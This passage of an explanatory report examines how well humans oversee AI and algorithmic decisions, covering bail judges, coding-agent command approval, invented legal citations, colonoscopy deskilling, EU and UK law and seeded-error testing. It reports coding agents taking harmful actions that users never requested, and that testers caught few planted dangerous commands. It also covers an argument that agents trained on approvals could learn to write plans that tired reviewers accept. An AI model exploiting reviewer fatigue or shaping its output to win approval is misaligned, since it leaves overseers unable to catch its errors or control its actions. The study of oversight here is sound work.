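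Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by relying on the court's almost random assignment of judges. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants and a lenient one releases 90. The two see similar defendants, so the lenient judge's results give some idea of how the strict judge's detainees would have behaved. The researchers extended this pattern across all the judges to estimate how much misconduct would follow if the algorithm alone decided. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse just for being lenient.

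On average, the judges' decisions to overrule the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by overruling it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

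The judges resemble the radiologists who gave an accurate AI too little weight. Information that the algorithm lacks helps a person only if they know which parts of it matter. These judges had little opportunity to learn this, because a judge who detains someone never finds out whether the detention was necessary.

Judges also have reasons other than its accuracy to follow advice. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others.

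Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. An earlier version of the paper suggests the reason is that judges who follow a recommendation are less exposed to blame if the defendant reoffends. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants barely changed, so public scrutiny made these judges follow the algorithm more often without making their decisions more accurate.

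### Approving a coding agent's commands

A developer who supervises a coding agent can read each command before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because if 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they found a mistake in it.

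Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous commands in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, one request for permission showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

According to the published counts, the testers would have added little to the automated check. They refused six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, so having a person review everything it let through would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

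The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the experiment to justify replacing most permission requests with the automated check, and people get more work out of an agent that interrupts them less.

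Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. An organisation that relies on its developers to approve every action may not know that some of them have stopped doing so.

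### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers who use AI to write a court filing can check in a few minutes whether a cited judgment exists by looking it up in a legal database, but they have to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. They also face fines and suspension if they cite cases that a language model has made up.

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions dating from that year. By October 10, 2026, the total had reached 2,184, according to the company Vaquill. Canadian courts flagged fictitious citations in seven decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026, according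 to Law360 Canada (2026).

People whose job includes checking other people's citations have also missed fabricated ones. The database attributes the AI material in a May 2026 Supreme Court of Georgia case to both a prosecutor and a judge. The court threw out the trial court's order and imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

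Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford notes that the problem persists despite court orders about AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. People who switch to specialist software still need to check its output. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools that search real documents still hallucinate, or present false information as fact, 17% to 33% of the time.

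These cases show that people sometimes skip a check even when it is quick and skipping it risks serious penalties. They do not show how often this happens, because nobody counts the filings in which a lawyer used AI and checked every citation. The rising totals could reflect more use of AI, more searching by opponents, or more judges writing about what they find. The database also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. An opponent can quickly show that a case does not exist, but has to read a real one closely to show that a filing misrepresents it.

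### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

The hotline workers could correct the risk score because they already knew how to judge a call. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the hotline adopted the program would do as well. Experienced people may also get worse at a task once AI does part of it, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. For example, an endoscopist who has become worse at finding polyps is less likely to notice one that the AI fails to mark.

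Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a decline at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced a program that marks suspected polyps on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

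| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI help may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

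But the study compared two periods, and the AI was not the only thing that changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the result. The researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

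Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, more of them were men, and their reasons for having the examination were different. The decline was about the same size after adjusting for age and sex. It was steepest at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, which could partly be because their earlier rates were unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, found per colonoscopy did not change.

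The results with the AI on are another reason for caution. In earlier trials, such programs raised detection by about eight percentage points. In this study, doctors using the AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Something may therefore have lowered detection both with and without the AI, such as haste, a different mix of patients, or a habit of searching less carefully that doctors kept even with the AI on.

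Three months is also a short time for doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. If the AI did cause the decline, reduced effort seems a more likely explanation than lost ability. To find out, researchers could randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months and then test all of them without it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who leave a task to an agent get less practice at finding evidence and questioning conclusions. They also have to approve so many steps that they stop reading them. If developers then treat approval as a sign of success and train the agent on it, the agent may learn to write confident, simplified plans that tired people will accept.

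Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and the evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, but that is fatigue within a session, which a break might cure, whereas lost skill takes practice to restore. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite on declining skills concerns people who use AI to do their own work, such as writing essays, rather than people who oversee it. They present the training loop as a risk and do not measure it in any real system.

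They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but only studies that follow the same people for years could show whether it fails. Whether or not it does, their proposed remedies still apply. They recommend breaks and rotation against fatigue, regular work without AI to preserve skill, and planted errors to detect a decline caused by fatigue or loss of skill.

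### What people say about checking

Surveys cover far more workplaces than these case studies but ask about checking in different ways. In Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, a survey of more than 1,000 employed Americans, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. A survey by the research group Epoch AI asked workers how much they changed AI outputs. They kept about two thirds with at most minor edits, revised 27% more extensively, and reworked or redid 5%.

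Epoch AI cautions that the amount of editing does not directly measure the quality of the output. It also does not measure whether workers checked the output, because a worker who reads a report carefully and finds nothing wrong changes as little as one who never reads it.

Some errors get past the first user. In an April survey of American workers (Founder Reports, 2026), 63% of top executives and vice presidents reported having to clean up work that relied on AI, compared with 38% of employees without management duties. Executives see more people's work, so they have more chances to find such problems. They were also a small part of the sample.

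There is less evidence on how people decide when to check. Zapier's *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (2026) reports that 45% of executives either limit human oversight to high-stakes work or have none at all. The figure doesn't separate these two groups, which matters because limiting oversight to high-stakes work is sensible if people can recognise that work beforehand. Zapier sells automation software and Resume Now sells tools for job seekers, so neither is a disinterested source.

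People also use shortcuts to decide whether an answer needs a closer look. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In other studies, people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. These shortcuts save time, but the court cases show that trusting citations without opening them can go badly wrong.

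The survey results are more reassuring than those of Anthropic's experiment, but both can be right. If 65% of workers always review AI output and catch half of its errors, while the rest never look, the workers as a whole catch about a third of the errors. Some people may also count a glance as reviewing. Every tester who approved a dangerous command had a chance to read it first, and some might honestly say that they had reviewed it. To compare what people say with what they do, researchers would need survey answers and activity records from the same people.

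### Comparing the field with the laboratory

Recommendations influence people at work as well as in experiments. In the bail study, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the risk score where the algorithm's advice changed from release to detain. Some of that fall may reflect the higher risk score itself, but Albright's natural experiment also shows that the recommendation has its own effect. The judges' poor record when they overruled the algorithm matches the laboratory finding that experts often fail to benefit from advice that is better than their own judgement.

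The child-welfare hotline workers coped better with wrong advice than the readers in the mammography experiment did. The two results are not directly comparable, because the mammography researchers planted definite errors, while most of the wrong risk scores were only slightly off. But the hotline workers, unlike the readers, also had a phone call and a set of records that did not depend on the faulty score.

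Local information seems to explain their success better than real consequences do. Some lawyers cite invented cases in court filings even though they risk their reputations, and elections changed what judges did without making them more accurate. Consequences can encourage people to check, but also to choose whatever is easiest to defend.

A laboratory study by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues raises doubts about whether feedback also helps people at work, who eventually see some results. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports that an AI in the study wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those less sensitive. In one experiment, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment, but doctors who saw these results still failed to recognise that it was useless. The researchers think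 the effect may be weaker in specialties where doctors constantly adjust treatment, but they did not test this in a clinic.

Field records, unlike laboratory records, usually leave out errors that nobody noticed. All five cases had to use a substitute for the right answer, and each substitute left out some errors.

| Case | What stood in for the right answer | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
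| Child-welfare calls | Recalculated scores and the results of home visits | Children at risk in families that nobody visited |
| Bail decisions | Misconduct by released defendants, plus estimates for the rest | Which detained defendants would have behaved well |
| Coding agents | Dangerous commands that researchers planted | Harm from real commands that nobody flagged |
| Court filings | Searches by opponents and judges | Invented or misquoted cases that nobody looked up |
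| Colonoscopy | Adenomas that doctors found | Adenomas that everyone missed |

This gap means the recorded number can rise while the actual number falls. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 invented citations in one year, and opponents and judges find 10% of them. The next year lawyers file 500, but opponents and judges search harder and find 40%. The number on record doubles from 100 to 200, although the number filed has halved.

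Surveys cannot measure what share of errors people catch, because people cannot report errors they never noticed. Of the five cases, only Anthropic's gives a true detection rate, and it comes from an experiment rather than from developers' everyday work.

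## How an organisation can show that its oversight works

Regulators, courts and patients can rarely watch a radiologist or a loan officer at work, so they have to judge an organisation's oversight from what it shows them, such as policies, records and test results. A record that a person approved a decision does not show whether that person looked for errors or could have found any.

### What the law asks for

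The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, policing and health care. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
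- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border control.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed it because technical standards, guidance and national regulators were not ready. Under the amending law, available on EUR-Lex, it will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their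 design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

Even then, Article 14 will not set a minimum detection rate. A supplier could provide a manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button, and reviewers might still miss most errors. All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had completed AI training, but wrong advice still lowered their scores.

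Data protection law already gives companies a reason to prove that a person took part in a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect people. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to this rule. Having a person at the end of the process may not be enough. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 SCHUFA case, in which the EU's Court of Justice found that a credit score amounted to a solely automated decision because the lender relied so heavily on it.

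In the UK, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The data protection regulator, the ICO, explains its test in *Meaningful human involvement*. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

The ICO applied this test to employers who use software to score job applicants. It found evidence that the software was often making decisions that most employers thought it only supported. In one of the ICO's examples, the software marks each applicant red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Two applicants for the same job can fall under different rules,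 depending on whether anyone read their answers.

The ICO's detailed guidance on automated decisions, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is a draft from March. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### Whether the duty is worth keeping

In 2022 Ben Green reviewed the evidence on policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. According to Chiodo and colleagues' summary, he argues that such policies generally fail to fix the flaws in controversial algorithms, while making the algorithms look legitimate and shielding agencies and suppliers from blame. Requiring a reviewer who cannot find the errors may leave the public worse off, because an agency can then defend a system that it might otherwise have had to withdraw.

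The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, reached a similar conclusion. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight. Some concern the technology, such as the belief that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. Others concern how people and systems work together, such as the belief that explanations improve oversight or that a reviewer can make up for a poor system.

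Two of the assumptions are that reviewers have the authority to overrule the system and that they want to protect the people affected. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff could stop wrongly calculated debt notices, but their targets rewarded them for the number they sent out. Spotting errors better would not have solved either problem.

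Another risk is that a reviewer who adds nothing makes people trust the AI more. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes studies in which people felt more comfortable with AI when a human was involved. The article calls the AI Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve", but recommends that organisations design oversight better rather than abandon it. It also notes that a human can do more than catch errors. For example, a doctor can explain a diagnosis or reconsider it when the patient objects.

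Another good reason to keep the duty is that some reviewers catch errors, as the child-welfare hotline workers did when the software gave them wrong scores. The duty also makes suppliers build a way to override the system, which reviewers need in order to act on the errors they spot. Green's criticism is most convincing when an organisation names a reviewer but offers no evidence that the reviewer helps. The legal scholar Johann Laux has proposed principles for oversight that, as the EDPS describes them, include sharing the results of tests of how well the oversight works. Sharing these results would answer much of the criticism if the tests measure the right thing.

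### Why approval rates prove little

The easiest figure to report is how often reviewers agree with the AI, but a high rate is not enough on its own to tell whether they are careful, because a careful reviewer of an accurate system will also agree with it nearly all the time. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The ICO advised in 2019 that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendations, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

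Suppose an AI program at a benefits office works out from payslips whether each applicant qualifies. Three reviewers each approve 97% of its answers:

| How the reviewer works | AI errors in 1,000 files | Files rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and finds every error | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Approves everything unread, except files with a missing page | 30 | 30 | About 1 |
| Notices only glaring errors | 300 | 30 | 30 |

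The approval rate is the same for all three reviewers, but the detection rate is 100% for the first, about 3% for the second and 10% for the third. A lower approval rate would not prove that a reviewer was careful either. The bail judges often overruled the algorithm, and most would have done better by overruling it at random.

Other records can reveal a failure to check, but they cannot prove that a reviewer checked. Someone who approves 400 files in an hour averages nine seconds on each and cannot have read them, but someone who spends five minutes on each may still miss the errors. Written reasons are also weak evidence, since most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices.

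### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

An organisation can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting wrong AI answers in their work, as researchers do in experiments. Security staff who screen X-ray images already use a version of this called Threat Image Projection. According to the EDPS, the software inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether they caught each one.

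At the benefits office, someone outside the review team could prepare 225 files with known answers, including 25 where the AI's answer is wrong and 200 where it is right. The reviewer would get these files mixed in with ordinary work and would not be able to tell them apart. The office would remove them before they affected a payment. The test needs files where the AI is right because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 25 errors.

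| | 25 seeded errors | 200 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Approved | 5 | 180 |

The reviewer caught 20 of the 25 seeded errors, a detection rate of 80%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%, so the reviewer may be missing anywhere from about 9% to 39% of errors. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would take around 250 seeded errors. An office with ten reviewers could reach that number by pooling their results, but this would give the detection rate for the team as a whole rather than for each reviewer.

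The false alarm rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The reviewer therefore approves 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of Z(0.90) − Z(0.20) = 1.28 + 0.84 ≈ 2.1.

A d′ of 2.1 is respectable, but what it means for the office depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the test, half of the reviewer's 40 rejections were of real errors. Now suppose that the AI errs in 1% of everyday cases and the reviewer performs exactly as before. Out of 10,000 files:

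- 100 have wrong answers, of which the reviewer rejects 80 and approves 20
- 9,900 have right answers, of which the reviewer rejects 990.

Only 80 of the 1,070 rejected files, or about 7.5%, contain real errors. The reviewer sends back about 12 correct files for every error caught. For half of the rejected files to contain errors, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%.

Whether this reviewer helps depends on what happens to a rejected file. If a specialist rechecks it and always gets it right, only the 20 missed errors remain, and the office's accuracy rises from 99% without the reviewer to 99.8%. If a rejection reverses the AI's answer, accuracy falls to 89.9%. Auditors therefore have to follow the rejected files to the final decision.

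False alarms can also wear down the people who follow them up. In April 2025 two men allegedly carried firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where guards searched visitors flagged by AI scanners. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the guards may have grown tired and complacent after searching so many people who had no weapons.

### What seeded errors cannot test

An organisation can plant only errors it knows how to construct, and these are likely to be easier to catch than errors every reviewer has missed so far. Suppose half of the benefits program's real errors resemble the planted ones, and the reviewer catches 80% of them. The other half are of a kind nobody has noticed, and the reviewer catches 10% of those. The true detection rate is then 45%, but a test with planted errors would put it at about 80%. Planting more errors of the same kind would make that estimate more precise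 without bringing it closer to 45%.

The people who prepare the test can make mistakes too. While testing AI tools on financial documents, Ahuja found that one answer in the study's answer key was wrong (*The Checking Problem*, 2026). Two AI models had lost marks for answering correctly, and a third had looked perfect because it gave the same wrong answer. The automatic checks all missed the error, and Ahuja found it only by investigating a result that looked implausible.

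Seeding errors may also make reviewers more alert. If the AI errs in 1% of cases and the office adds errors to another 1%, reviewers meet errors twice as often. Seeding also can't show whether an AI steers people's judgment calls when none of the options is an error. An organisation could test for this by randomly varying which defensible option the AI recommends, as the researchers did in Anthropic's trial.

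A second reviewer can help an organisation estimate how many real errors get through. The EDPS describes a parallel version of the "four-eyes principle", in which two people assess the same case without knowing each other's decision. Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, including 24 that the first also found. The first reviewer caught 24 of the second's 30, or 80%. If the two work independently and every error is equally easy to find, the first reviewer's 40 errors are about 80% of the total, so there are about 50 errors in all. Together they found 46, so about four remain. But the estimate leaves out any kind of error that neither reviewer can detect.

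The organisation can also compare a random sample of decisions with later outcomes, such as biopsy results. This can reveal errors that nobody anticipated. But the EDPS warns that a sample may miss errors that mainly affect a small group, so an organisation may need to sample such groups more heavily.

### Checking the whole arrangement

Oversight can fail even when the reviewer is good. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It distinguishes three levels of effectiveness, each more demanding than the last. The right-hand column suggests how an organisation could provide evidence for each.

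| Level | What people have to do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits | Unannounced drills that time the takeover |
| Error detection | Notice bad output and decide whether to override it | Seeded errors mixed with correct answers |
| Synergy | Correct the errors and leave good output alone, so that the pair may outperform either member | A comparison of the pair with the AI alone and the person alone |

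An organisation that has tested its oversight at one level should not claim that it works at the next. In the benefits example, the reviewer catches most of the AI's errors, but if every rejection reverses the AI's answer, the office does worse than the AI would alone.

Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight of single cases from oversight of the system as a whole. A radiologist may correct one report, while a developer watches for a gradual decline across thousands and retrains the model. A compliance officer may use patients' reports to demand retraining. The distinction matters because people can correct many individual errors without realising that the software is faulty, as the hotline workers did. The framework came out of discussions at a 2025 seminar of researchers from several fields. Organisations can use it to plan and document oversight, but nobody has yet shown that those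 that follow it catch more errors.

Chiodo and colleagues classify arrangements by how much the person's input can change the result. They use a route planner as an example:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the driver can only accept or ignore the route.
- In *endpoint action*, the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one.
- In *involved interaction*, the planner keeps asking questions, and each answer can change what it works out next. It may end up suggesting a train.

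They want the law to require at least endpoint action and ideally involved interaction, although they accept that more interaction makes it harder to trace who caused a mistake. Their classification comes from computability theory, the mathematics of what a computer can work out, and describes how much influence a person could have, not how well they would use it. For example, the analysts in Anthropic's trial worked closely with the agent and still usually sided with it.

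Outsiders may also struggle to tell these arrangements apart. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a system can prompt a person to answer an important question and then not use the answer. An auditor could test for this by changing the person's answer in a copy of the case and running the system again. If the result never changes, the person had no influence on it.

Oversight failures can be sorted by cause into five groups: the AI, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as bad laws. The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris involved several of these, though the alarm system did not use AI. The alarm worked, but its message did not give the fire's exact location. The employee on duty, who was in their third day on the job, sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade.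 A drill that required someone to reach the right attic would probably have revealed the problem, whereas testing whether the employee noticed alarms would not have.

### How much a person still has to inspect

An organisation also has to show that its reviewers have enough time. Ahuja measured how much AI output a person must inspect to keep the remaining errors below 1% of all items. The study tested four AI models on six kinds of financial paperwork task, such as extracting figures from fund documents and checking whether accounts add up. Ahuja assumed that the reviewer starts with the answers the AI is least confident in. For each tool, the study set a cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

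| What the AI had to do | Share a person must inspect | Configurations that stayed within the 1% limit | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Also cite sources and state its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Also check its own answers | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Citations and confidence scores roughly halved the work without making the AI more accurate. Self-checking and the other option that reduced the workload both broke the error limit, though Ahuja presents self-checking as the only option that did. The other option broke it in three of 20 configurations, which differs from self-checking by one configuration.

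The 100% in the top row follows from the method, because a reviewer who sorts only by confidence can't rank the AI's answers when it gives no confidence scores. A firm could use other information, such as results from a pilot. Every model extracted the fixed fields without error, so a firm that knew this could check far fewer of them. Confidence scores also vary in usefulness. When the AI summarised real filings, its scores were barely better than chance at separating right statements from wrong ones.

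The calculation also seems to assume that the reviewer finds every error in the part they inspect. With citations and confidence scores, about 5.2% of the AI's answers were wrong. If the uninspected part contains errors equal to 1% of all answers, the other 4.2% are in the part the reviewer reads. A reviewer who detects 80% of errors would miss a fifth of those, and the final error rate would be about 1.8%, nearly twice the limit. An organisation therefore needs to know its reviewers' detection rate before it decides how much they can skip.

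The law may also limit what an organisation can leave unchecked. A bank can reasonably skip checking half of its extracted fund fees if the remaining errors are tolerable. But an employer that leaves the low-scoring half of its applications unread is doing much the same as the hiring manager in the ICO's example. Under UK law, that employer must either have someone properly consider every applicant or treat the unread rejections as automated decisions. If it treats them as automated, it must tell those applicants about the decision and let them contest it and ask for a person to step in.
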